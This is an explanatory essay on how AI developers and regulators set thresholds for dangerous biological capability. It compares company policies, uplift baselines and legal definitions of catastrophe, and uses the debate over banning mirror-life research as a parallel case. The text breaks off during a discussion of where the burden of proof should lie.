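# Where to set the threshold for dangerous biological capability in AI

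## What a biological capability threshold is and where today's lie

A biological capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI model's developer must add stronger safeguards or stop. The worry is that a general-purpose model able to teach, plan and troubleshoot like a trained biologist could help someone build a weapon that kills very large numbers of people. Anthropic published the first version of its policy on such dangers in September 2023. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, the leading AI companies promised to say what level of severe risk they would not tolerate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by the evaluation group METR: of twelve published company safety policies, nine contain capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a model's release and eight give conditions for halting its development.

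The danger line is the level of capability at which a model would make a mass-casualty biological attack materially more likely. Nobody knows where it is, and nobody can find it by experiment, because the only conclusive test would be an actual attack. A rule still needs a line that a company can check a model against before release, so companies choose one in advance, called the capability threshold. The distance between the threshold and the danger line is the margin. If the margin is too thin, one bad test or one unexpectedly large jump in capability between models can put a model past both lines at once. If it is too wide, the safeguards restrict biologists, doctors and students whose questions endanger no one.

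People disagree about how much margin to leave between the threshold and the danger. Some would leave a wide one. Others want developers to act only when there is evidence that a model actually helps people cause biological harm, and still others would rely less on the threshold and more on physical controls and public defences.

Danger may increase gradually, which makes a threshold harder to set. A barrier to entry is anything that keeps a person who wants a biological weapon from having one, such as a lack of skill, materials, money or colleagues. Part of the skill is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people learn through practice and example. Successive models might each lower one of these barriers a little, without any single release clearly changing the level of danger.

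### Uplift, and compared with what

Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with a stated baseline, such as the internet alone. The choice of baseline can affect measured uplift as much as the model does. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body in which large developers compare their safety practices, describes two kinds of baseline. Some companies, including Amazon and Meta, compare a model with the research and tools publicly available today. Others compare it with what was available in a fixed past year.

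A comparison with today's tools measures marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing tools already allow. This is often the right measure for a single release, but it can mislead over a series of releases. Suppose (the figure is invented) that each year's best public model makes some task ten per cent easier than the previous year's did. A developer who always compares with last year's tools will report ten per cent every year, even though the task becomes nearly twice as easy over seven years. The Frontier Model Forum calls this the "shifting goalpost" problem. Comparing every new model with the tools of one fixed year avoids it, but as those tools become outdated, the comparison becomes less informative about what a new model changes. The Forum does not recommend one baseline over the other.

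### Kinds of threshold

The same brief sorts thresholds into four types, which get harder to apply as they get closer to what people care about.

A compute threshold is the simplest kind. The developer adds up the processing power that goes into training and compares it with a fixed number, and can do this even before the model exists. But compute doesn't directly measure biological capability, and more compute does not always mean more risk.

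A capability threshold specifies something a model can do. Testers can more or less check whether a model has reached it, and capability tracks danger better than compute does. But the tests assess only the model, and harm also depends on the circumstances of the people who use it. For example, a model that can give expert advice may cause no harm because nobody who wants to misuse the advice has a laboratory.

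An outcome-based threshold is defined by how much a model would contribute to a harmful scenario, such as a non-expert producing a weapon with its help. This ties the threshold to real events, but only if it uses realistic and reasonably complete scenarios, which are difficult to write.

A risk threshold states in numbers the likelihood and severity of harm that the developer will not accept. It measures the right thing directly, and at present nobody can calculate it reliably. Anterola and colleagues set out what the calculation would involve. For each route to an attack, the expected yearly harm is

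$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

where *N* is the number of attempts expected in a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the harm done by a success. Work this out once for a world with the model and once for a world without it, take the difference, add up the differences over all the routes, and the total is the harm that the model adds.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is one attempt a decade, with a 1% chance of success, and that a successful attack kills 10,000 people. That comes to 10 expected deaths a year. A model that doubled both the number of attempts and the chance of success would raise the figure to 40, adding 30 expected deaths a year. But if each of the three inputs were ten times too low, the estimate would be a thousand times too low. Errors that large are plausible for rare events with almost no track record.

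Anterola and colleagues also multiply the result by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for ordinary public access through the developer's own servers and lower for access restricted to approved users. It can rise above 1 for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Some developers of open-weight models set no thresholds at all. When Anterola and colleagues applied their method to biology, they concluded that the evidence is too thin to yield a defensible number.

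So companies have mostly settled for capability thresholds, sometimes with an outcome mixed in. The Frontier Model Forum found that its members' thresholds differ only slightly. A model crosses the threshold if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to get, make or use a biological weapon, compared with the other resources open to them. The Forum cautions that information alone may not get anyone past practical requirements such as access to a laboratory, so a company should treat the crossing as a reason for further assessment or safeguards. Read that way, the industry's common threshold is meant to lie short of the danger line, though the Forum's brief gives no estimate of how far short.

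### The companies' wording

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial guide to Anthropic's policy, defines CB-1 more fully. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a lower threshold, High, and an upper one, Critical. The same definitions appear as Tiers 2 and 3 in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties. Google DeepMind's threshold is "CBRN uplift level 1" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The Frontier Model Forum recorded the wording of that threshold in May 2025, before Google DeepMind issued a new version of its framework in September.

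| Threshold | What the model can do | Assumed user | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly help to make or obtain, and then deploy, a known weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Person or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Online resources of 2023, under the earlier version called CBRN-3 |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Stand in for the rare, world-class specialists whom a novel weapon would require | Well-resourced team that lacks those specialists | The specialists themselves |
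| OpenAI High | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Novice with basic relevant training | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical | Enable the development of a highly dangerous novel threat, or carry out the whole process of making a threat without human intervention | An expert in the first case, nobody in the second | None stated |
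| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift level 1 (May 2025) | Significantly help with dual-use scientific protocols, so that the user becomes substantially more able to cause mass casualties | Actor with few resources | None stated |

In the company thresholds, "novice" means someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, but no specialist experience, rather than any member of the public. Microsoft's framework classes someone with a general scientific education as "medium-skilled" and has a separate, higher level for models that significantly lower the barriers for low-skilled people. Two companies can therefore both say they guard against helping the unskilled but mean different people.

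Other differences are easy to miss. OpenAI's High threshold requires only that the novice can *create* a known threat, whereas CB-1 also covers deploying it. All else equal, that puts OpenAI's line a little earlier. OpenAI's baseline of 2021 predates ChatGPT, so the model is up against search engines and textbooks and not against its own predecessors. And nearly everything hangs on the adjectives. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that "significant", "meaningful" and "material" have no agreed meaning and that each developer has to use its judgement. Two companies with identical sentences could act at quite different points. (Whether any test can settle when a model meets such wording is a separate doubt. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of one of Anthropic's decisions, draws attention to its dependence on labour-intensive human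 evaluations.)

The wording of a threshold can also change. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from May 26, 2026, revised the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' terms, the old text described help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new text requires that the model could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout a weapons project. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it looks like more than that. A model can greatly help a team of experts without being able to replace the best of them, and such a model seems to have been nearer to the old threshold than it is to the new one.

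None of these definitions mentions biological design tools, which are specialised models trained on biological data such as DNA or protein sequences. But the boundary between these tools and general-purpose models is blurring. For example, one of the automated tests Anthropic uses for CB-2 requires the model to design RNA sequences.

### What a company has to do at the line

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy required the company to apply stricter protections, called ASL-3, to a model that reached a threshold. Some of these protections guard the model's parameters against theft. The rest guard against misuse, and Anthropic planned them in layers: checks on who gets access, automatic filters on questions and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for responding quickly when someone gets past the other layers.

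Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, a complete rewrite that took effect in February 2026, loosened the link between crossing a threshold and the consequences. *Section 2*, another page of the unofficial guide, says the new version puts less emphasis on ruling a threshold in or out and more on assessing overall risk. Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports covering all its deployed models, and when a new model is significantly more capable, the company has to discuss how it alters the last report. A later revision adds that Anthropic remains free to pause development even where the policy does not require it, but this creates no obligation to do so.

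If the risk that remains with safeguards in place exceeds an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further measures bring that risk down. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, including a report on how well the safeguards work, and advises the leadership on whether release is safe enough. A model can be released even if it reaches the upper threshold, called Critical. In November 2026 OpenAI judged that two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, met the Critical threshold for *cybersecurity*, and released them with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

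When tests are inconclusive, companies can apply a threshold's safeguards before anyone has established that the model has crossed it, a practice called precautionary activation. In *ChatGPT agent*, its safety report on a product that could browse the web and run code, OpenAI said it was treating the launch as High even though it lacked definitive evidence of the relevant ability. According to its governance framework, OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. This widens the safety margin without changing the threshold's wording, because the safeguards start once testers are no longer confident that the model is below the threshold.

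Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic now specifies the size of its safety margin. OpenAI promises only "appropriate safety margins" in its governance framework. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in the scaling of models, but in October 2024 the company reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions of that kind. It had relied on observation and rough forecasts instead, and thought the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale.

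### Where the newest models stand

The most capable public models from Anthropic and OpenAI are past the lower threshold but, in each company's judgement, short of the upper one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release on November 17, lists separate sets of tests for High and Critical biological capability. OpenAI classified both models, Astra and Sol, as High. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews such reports closely, found slightly lower scores than before on the High-level tests and small net progress on the Critical-level ones. He doubts that the models deserve the Critical label but is "not so confident that they don't".

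Anthropic sells its top model in two forms. Fable is open to everyone and blocks risky work in biology, while Mythos is the same model with looser restrictions, for users the company has vetted. In its *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, dated September 1, Anthropic judges "with some uncertainty" that the model has CB-1 capabilities but falls short of CB-2. It also treats Claude Opus 5, another recent model, as CB-1 and not CB-2. Version 5.2 of Fable and Mythos, released on November 9, keeps the two forms, with biology safeguards on Fable and an application process for organisations that want Mythos for biomedical research (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

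Anthropic judged that the earlier Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, even though it said that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Until Anthropic revised CB-2 in late May 2026, the threshold was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic has not said that Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold, and "well-resourced" does not mean the same as "moderately resourced".

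The position of the threshold also only partly determines how tightly a company restricts a model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported in August that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work. The model's CB-1 status did not change. A company can thus reduce some of the drawbacks of an early threshold by targeting its safeguards better, or undermine the threshold by making them weak, without changing the published threshold.

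### What the law counts as a catastrophe

Legislators have instead defined the harm. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act both concern catastrophic risk, which Anterola and colleagues summarise as the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for the dangers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Under the accompanying code of practice, developers publish a summary of how they assess and mitigate those dangers. OpenAI uses one governance framework for both the Californian and European regimes, and its definition of systemic risk includes a version of the American figures: more than 50 fatalities, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident.

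These figures define the kind of event a developer must guard against, but the developer still chooses the capability threshold. Anterola and colleagues object that the companies' thresholds are ad hoc and hard to compare. They argue that outsiders therefore cannot verify whether a model has crossed one, and that a company with strict thresholds comes under pressure to match its laxer rivals. They want a common minimum that any company could exceed.

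Fifty casualties is also a smaller catastrophe than those the company thresholds describe. Google DeepMind's wording refers to a mass-casualty event and Anthropic's to catastrophic damage, and the upper thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI concern weapons that nobody has made yet. OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from its legal document. A model that helped someone injure sixty people would meet the statutory definition but might be far from enabling a pandemic. A company aiming to prevent the statutory event would therefore have a lower danger line than one aiming to prevent mass death, and would have to set its threshold lower to keep the same margin.

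## The case for drawing the line well short of the danger

People can want a wide margin without believing that today's models are dangerous. They worry that by the time anyone can show that a model is dangerous, it will be too late to do much about it. Several arguments lead to that conclusion, and answering one often doesn't answer the others.

### Reasons to stop early

Capability tests are inexact. A model may do worse in a test than in the hands of a persistent user, so a model that appears to be just below the danger line may already be above it. OpenAI accepts a version of this argument when it treats a model as High because it cannot rule out that the model belongs there. If overshooting is much worse than stopping too soon, the threshold should be set below the danger line, by a margin that depends on how good the tests are.

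Better tests would not speed up safeguards or laws. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, recall that in January 1946 six governments agreed that the new United Nations should set up a commission on atomic energy. The United States had already used the bomb. A partial test ban followed in 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, but neither completely stopped the spread of nuclear weapons. Adam Day, who heads the Geneva office of a United Nations policy research centre, thinks regulators tend to take a technology seriously only once markets depend on it. "The problem isn't anticipation — it's policy lag," he said at a debate described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026).

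American biology policy has the same lag. President Trump ordered new rules for risky biological research in May 2025 (AllSides, 2025), and they came out more than fourteen months later, in July 2026. Anthropic released version 5.2 of its top model only ten weeks after the safety report on version 5.1. If lawmakers start work only when the danger appears, several more models will be out before they finish.

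Some steps also can't be undone. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall an open-weight model that others have downloaded, and a scientist can't unpublish a method. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, consider two ways of governing a technology without stopping it early. Adaptive governance, which changes the rules as evidence comes in, needs reliable early warnings, while reactive governance, which responds to harm, needs the harm to be containable. Kalra and colleagues expect neither condition to hold for mirror life, a hypothetical kind of organism built from mirror-image molecules.

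Work that the rules permit also shortens the path for people who ignore the rules. Suppose, for illustration, that building some weapon would take ten hard pieces of research beyond today's science, and the rules allow nine of them. If lawful scientists publish those nine and stop, a malicious group that could never have done them needs to do only the tenth. This problem remains even if everyone can see exactly where the danger lies and every legitimate laboratory obeys the rules, so neither better testing nor faster lawmaking would solve it.

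Then there are the stakes. A line that comes too early costs some delay and some lost discoveries, and a line that comes too late may cost a pandemic. Cuéllar and colleagues take this view of mirror life, where they judge the risks too serious to wait and the costs of acting small. An early line is worth its price when

$$p \times L > C$$

where *p* is the chance that the early line prevents a catastrophe that a later line would have let through, *L* is the loss in that catastrophe and *C* is what the early line costs. Say a catastrophe would kill ten million people. If the early line cuts its probability by one in a thousand, it saves 10,000 lives on average, which would justify quite a lot of delayed medicine. If it cuts the probability by one in ten million, it saves one. Nobody can measure *p* well, and a big enough *L* makes almost any *p* look decisive. So the argument needs some independent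 reason to think the catastrophe plausible. Without one it would forbid far too much.

### Triggers agreed before a crisis

In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) argues for deciding on a threshold in advance. He describes a night in 2023 when he received an alert about a dangerous infection in one family abroad. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once, and Panjabi told him to wait. His team had already agreed that sustained spread from person to person would mean a pandemic was starting, and the hospital data they pulled showed no unusual rise in cases. He says the agreed trigger kept them from either dismissing a real emergency or escalating a false one.

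He wants the same discipline for AI and biology, and he names three signs, each with a response. The first is evidence that someone without advanced biological training used AI to get past experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement. In response, he wants independent testing of models before release, in place of voluntary disclosure by companies. The second is an order to a DNA supplier, or a run in an automated laboratory, for a worrying genetic sequence that an AI produced. For this he wants tools that mark and trace the output of biological design tools. The third is proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. For this he wants wider screening by the firms that supply DNA and laboratory services. A bipartisan Senate bill on such screening has not moved since January.

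Panjabi agrees with Bill Gates that AI crossed a line in biology this year, but says "nothing followed" because nobody had decided what should happen when it did. This criticism is too harsh on the companies, some of which did restrict their models at the lower thresholds. It is fairer to the government, because the accord that President Trump and several AI companies signed in early October is voluntary and largely leaves each company to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

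His signs are not especially early ones, though. He says that a model answering a dangerous question is not among them, and each of the three would show that a barrier to entry had already begun to weaken. Most of the actions he pairs with these signs would also have to come before them. Nobody would find the first sign without independent testing, or be able to tell that an AI produced a sequence without tracing tools already in place. The need to have these measures ready beforehand is a better argument for moving early than the one he makes.

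### The warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. Chemists can already make some of the opposite forms, and a mirror organism would be made entirely of them. No such organism exists, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one could be created in ten to 30 years. This makes mirror life an unusually clear case for asking how far short of a danger to draw the line, because scientists are debating where to stop before anyone has created the organism they fear.

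For years mirror life attracted more enthusiasm than worry. Ed Regis and the geneticist George Church suggested in *Regenesis* that it would be self-contained, unable to affect other life and therefore safe to experiment with (*From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, 2026). In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave two universities a total of nearly $4 million to work towards building and safely deploying mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, *Mirror Life*, 2025).

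In December 2024, 38 scientists reversed that judgement in *Science*. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argued that immune systems, and many of the predators that keep bacteria in check, recognise microbes largely by the handedness of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might evade both. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, and doubted that any countermeasure would work across whole ecosystems. Most had started out sceptical of the danger, and some had hoped to make a mirror bacterium themselves.

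They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in containment, unless compelling evidence emerges that the danger is not extraordinary. They also wanted to prevent the production of certain upstream components, such as a complete mirror genome, and to ensure that anyone who tried to make a mirror bacterium would still face several difficult, expensive and slow steps. This last request is in effect a safety margin, measured by how much work that person would have left to do. They proposed no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for research and medicine.

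The episode also bears on the argument from error, because experts had misjudged where the danger lay, and testing for progress towards a mirror cell would not have revealed their mistake. In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025), a former mirror-cell researcher at the University of Minnesota describes working on one part of the problem while also doing biosafety analysis, and still missing the warning signs until others presented the evidence. The researcher credits luck with the timely discovery and does not want to depend on it again.

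### What makes a good stopping point

A ban on making mirror bacteria does not settle how much of the work leading up to them is allowed. In *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025) agree that nobody should make the bacteria, and two of the five also signed the *Science* warning. They object that the warning was not specific enough about which precursor work may continue. Readers could take it to permit everything up to the point where the last step is almost trivial, or to forbid any research that might someday contribute. The second reading would stop the field, since all biochemistry might contribute.

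One proposal is to look for places to put barriers between ordinary biochemistry and the release of a mirror bacterium. Research would pause at each barrier while scientists and the public weigh what lies beyond it. They could then keep the barrier where it is or move it closer to release.

A good barrier has to be clear. A committee of the US National Academies once proposed allowing gene editing only for serious diseases, but Evans and colleagues think the word "serious" is too vague to serve as a barrier. Sickle cell disease plainly qualifies, but people disagree about deafness, and accepting each borderline case makes the next one easier to accept. There also has to be a good reason for putting the barrier where it is. If regulators ranked animals by intelligence and allowed human-animal embryos only below some score, they would have no good reason to stop at one species and not the next.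 Finally, the barrier has to be well short of the danger. A rule that let scientists build a fully capable mirror bacterium so long as they never released it would be clear but useless, because one careless or malicious person could then release it.

Those who favor drawing the line well short of the danger take as their model the line in gene editing between changes to an existing patient's body and changes that the patient's children would inherit. That line has held for about fifty years, and most European countries have put it into law. When more precise editing tools made it practical to alter embryos, people expected scientists to stop and think, because the line was clear to everyone.

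The mirror ribosome is the candidate that gets the most attention for mirror life. A ribosome is the part of a cell that builds its proteins. Evans and colleagues argue that a cell cannot live without one, so scientists could keep making other mirror components without moving towards an organism. They also argue that everyone would know when somebody had made a mirror ribosome. They do not call for this line but say it could serve as the prohibited step for now.

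People disagree about whether the mirror ribosome should be the red line, including those who fear mirror life. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, says in BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* that he would rather nobody made one, but he could accept it if its makers never went on to put it into a cell. At a September 2025 workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), one participant suggested the mirror ribosome as a red line, while another thought significant hurdles might remain beyond it. A third considered it premature to settle on any risk-reduction measures.

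### The firebreak

A senior physical scientist at RAND, an American policy research organisation, replied to Evans and colleagues in the same issue as the Minnesota researcher. The scientist praises their procedure as a way for legitimate researchers to decide what to allow. But any system of rules has to be designed on the assumption that somebody will break them. With other dangerous technologies, public health measures and other defences can limit the damage. A failure would still be serious, but with mirror life it could end the world.

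Everyone is protected at present because people who want to cause such a catastrophe cannot do the long and expensive foundational research themselves. "The way to stop them is to not do their work for them," the RAND scientist writes. Pausing points are therefore not enough. The rules need a firebreak, a stretch of undone research too wide for an illegitimate group to realistically cross. The scientist acknowledges that a firebreak may rule out useful science and may look excessive beside the rules for any other hazard.

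The two proposals could set the same line today, perhaps at the mirror ribosome, and still lead to different lines later. Under the slope model, a committee may review the ribosome, find good uses for it and move the barrier one step down the slope. The committee can later reverse that decision for a university laboratory but not for an outsider, because the knowledge is already public, so a firebreak can only get narrower.

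The margin between the line and the danger can also narrow while the line stays fixed and nobody crosses it. The United Nations Secretary-General's scientific advisers, as BBC Science Focus reports, warned in March 2026 that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, and so widen the range of people who might try. The Congressional Research Service noted that AI might lower the technical hurdles by improving genome design tools. Cuéllar and colleagues think a concerted effort, perhaps with help from AI and with $500 million to $1 billion in funding, might take less time than the usual estimate of more than ten years. The Congressional Research Service, summarising the technical report behind the *Science* warning, compared the effort needed to reach mirror life within a decade to the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion. These estimates don't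 measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that the size of the margin is known only roughly.

Sebastian Oehm, who signed the *Science* warning and co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, argues in BBC Science Focus from the history of regulating science that "you don't want to draw the line just before the final bad outcome", because even a small overstep then puts the world at risk. He adds that research is already eroding some of the possible lines while the discussion continues.

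### What an early line would forfeit

The chemist Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China gave the main reply in *Nature* in September 2025. Zhu (2025) accepts that a ban on making dangerous organisms should be uncontroversial, but he objects to hard limits on the basic research that comes long before that step. Mirror molecules are attractive as drugs because the body breaks them down more slowly than natural ones and reacts to them more mildly. Researchers are developing dozens of candidates for cancer, metabolic disease and other conditions, and Zhu expects that a mirror ribosome would greatly speed up the search for more. He also lists more speculative uses, such as calorie-free sweeteners, long-lasting data storage and enzymes that break down plastic.

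He argues that it would have been premature to ban alternating current long before cities had electricity. If a danger as remote as mirror life justified a moratorium, so would many other distant dangers in chemistry, physics and computer science. This is the weakness in *p* × *L* again, and it is a fair objection to any argument that relies only on the size of the catastrophe.

Part of the reply to Zhu misses him. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* points out that medicine does not need mirror bacteria, since chemists could make enough mirror molecules for treatments by other means. A brief from the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers, which United Nations University published, likewise separates mirror molecules, with low risks, from self-replicating mirror life, with extraordinarily high ones. Both are good reasons to give up the organism. Zhu is defending the ribosome,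 and giving that up might have a real cost. (He also has a stake in the answer. His laboratory has been trying to make a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016, and the proposed stopping point would end that project. Cuéllar and colleagues warn in general terms that some scientists may have an interest in protecting their own lines of work.)

Zhu would set a later checkpoint, waiting until scientists assemble the first ordinary, non-mirror self-replicating cell from biological parts. He says a mirror cell would be much harder to make, so governments would still have time to act and would know more by then. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues reject this kind of plan because they see few reliable early warning signs, whereas Zhu in effect treats the ordinary cell as one. Who is right depends on how much time would separate the ordinary cell from a mirror cell, and how quickly governments could act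 in that time. If the gap is ten years, waiting might work. If AI or a surge of funding cut it to two, governments would need to have their policy nearly finished before the checkpoint, which comes close to conceding that they should start now.

Some scientists doubt the danger. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, notes in BBC Science Focus that some short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in animals. Several common antibiotics should also work on mirror cells, he says, and he expects mirror bacteria to be far less of a threat than drug-resistant germs. Participants at the National Academies workshop heard that significant evidence for judging the threat is lacking. But Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the 2024 analysis in 2025 and supported its main findings, according to Cuéllar and colleagues. Researchers can investigate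 some of these disputes using mirror molecules, without making an organism, so they could keep learning about the threat during the early pause.

A moratorium in one country may also move the work elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service raised the possibility that American scientists would leave for places without one. Zhu works in China, and so does one of the four co-chairs of the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, an international panel that will recommend where to set limits. The panel had not published its report as of June 2026.

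### What the United States now prohibits

Funders acted before governments did. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reported in February 2026 that several American funders had confirmed they would not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, or had told the synthetic biologists they support to avoid enabling it. Britain's main public research funder did less than this, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

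The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued in July 2026, bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly, work that makes a biological agent more harmful. A footnote places the creation of mirror organisms in that category. The ban covers research that seeks such an outcome or runs a substantial risk of it. Research that merely could lead to such an outcome goes to an independent review body, which should normally give its recommendation within 90 days. The government may fund the work only if the reviewers are satisfied that it does not belong in the banned category.

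The policy does not mention mirror ribosomes. A project to build one as a step towards a mirror cell would probably fall under the ban, since it seeks the prohibited result. A project to build one for making drugs might go to review, or might fall outside the definitions if the ribosome does not count as a harmful agent. The only bright line in the American rule is therefore the organism itself, which is the late line that worried Evans and colleagues. Earlier work is judged case by case, so the policy does not guarantee a firebreak.

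The policy also does not bind privately funded research outside institutions that take federal life-science money, and the government says it would need new legislation to stop all such work. Nor does the policy cover purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) observed that this stops short of banning the use of AI in hazardous projects. Agencies have up to 180 days from July 20 to write their own detailed rules, so getting from presidential order to working procedure will have taken around twenty months.

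The delay already burdens researchers. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* keeps work the agency had identified as potentially dangerous on hold until the agency has its own requirements in place. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology would prefer investment in safe facilities and training to a ban. The society also said in a statement that the broad categories would impede the country's response to infectious disease. These objections concern gain-of-function research as a whole. Few people defend mirror life itself, so drawing an early line there does comparatively little harm.

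### From laboratory steps to AI models

The mirror-life dispute suggests that the distance to a catastrophe is best measured by how much a malicious group would still have to do for itself once everyone else had gone as far as the rules allow. A threshold for AI models could likewise depend on which barriers remain for a person who has all the help a permitted model can give. The margin would then shrink whenever some other tool removed one of those barriers, even if no model had improved.

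The tests that Evans and colleagues propose are harder for AI companies to meet. A laboratory either has a working mirror ribosome or it doesn't. Whether a model "significantly" helps a novice is a matter of degree, like whether a disease is "serious" in gene editing or how intelligent an animal is, and it has no natural cutoff. Anthropic's upper threshold is closer to a real boundary because it depends on whether a model can stand in for a world-class specialist. But that threshold is further down the slope, and the reason to prefer an early line is to avoid getting that far.

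The deeper difference is that scientists choose which mirror molecules to make, while the developer of a general-purpose AI model can't choose its abilities separately. Scientists can make a mirror protein and decline to make a mirror ribosome. Oehm finds the debate easier for that reason, since the useful work is on mirror molecules, which are not very dangerous, rather than on mirror bacteria, which are dangerous and not very useful. Training that makes an AI model better at reading papers, planning experiments and finding mistakes improves those skills for both vaccine research and weapons. There is no separate project to help novices with weapons that a funder could turn down, and the developer finds out what the model can do after training it.

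AI developers need a margin more than a mirror-biology laboratory does, because they discover a model's abilities after building it, while the laboratory knows in advance what it is trying to build. But widening the margin also means giving up more in AI. A laboratory that refuses to make a mirror ribosome loses the ribosome and whatever drugs it would have led to, whereas a developer that refuses to train or release a model because of its biological abilities also loses its uses in programming, teaching and medical research. Companies try to reduce this loss by releasing the model and blocking only the dangerous uses, so the benefits lost to an early threshold depend on how precisely they can block those uses.

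Nobody has yet created mirror life, but the leading AI companies have already released models beyond their own lower thresholds. For general-purpose models, the argument for stopping early therefore now applies mainly to the upper thresholds.

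## The case for acting only on demonstrated uplift

Some people who take biological weapons seriously still think that developers should restrict a model only when evidence shows that it adds to the risk from existing tools. They accept that AI could help someone build a weapon, but point out that a textbook or a university course could too. People can imagine plausible misuses of any useful technology, so if that were enough to justify restrictions, governments would have to restrict most of science.

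Predictions that a new technology will let untrained people make biological weapons have a poor record. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, points out that people have made them since the 1980s about one technology after another, including synthetic biology, DNA synthesis, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and now AI. In the weapons programmes she has studied, access to technology was not the main obstacle. She does not call AI harmless, but she wants any regulation to rest on long observation of what scientists can and cannot do with it in real laboratories.

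Past false alarms are a good reason to ask for evidence about the next warning, but they aren't evidence that it is false. Some of the earlier warnings may have been right about the danger but too early.

### Where the burden of proof lies

Much of the disagreement with those who want an early line is about what to do when the evidence is unclear. Suppose (the figures are invented) that people with an AI model complete some task 1.4 times as often as people with the internet alone, and that the uncertainty in the trial runs from 0.7 times to 2.6 times. Write *U* for the true ratio, with *U*<sub>low</sub> and *U*<sub>high</sub> for the ends of that range, and *U*<sub>max</sub> for the largest uplift anyone is willing to tolerate. One rule is to restrict the model only if

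$$U_{low} > 1$$

and the other is to restrict it unless

$$U_{high} < U_{max}$$

The first rule leaves this model alone, because the result is compatible with no effect at all. If the most anyone will tolerate is a doubling, the second rule restricts it. Small trials give wide ranges, so the rules conflict most where evidence is thinnest, and in biology it is usually thin. (A sensible version of the first rule would also ask for an effect big enough to matter, since a large trial could demonstrate an uplift of two per cent.)

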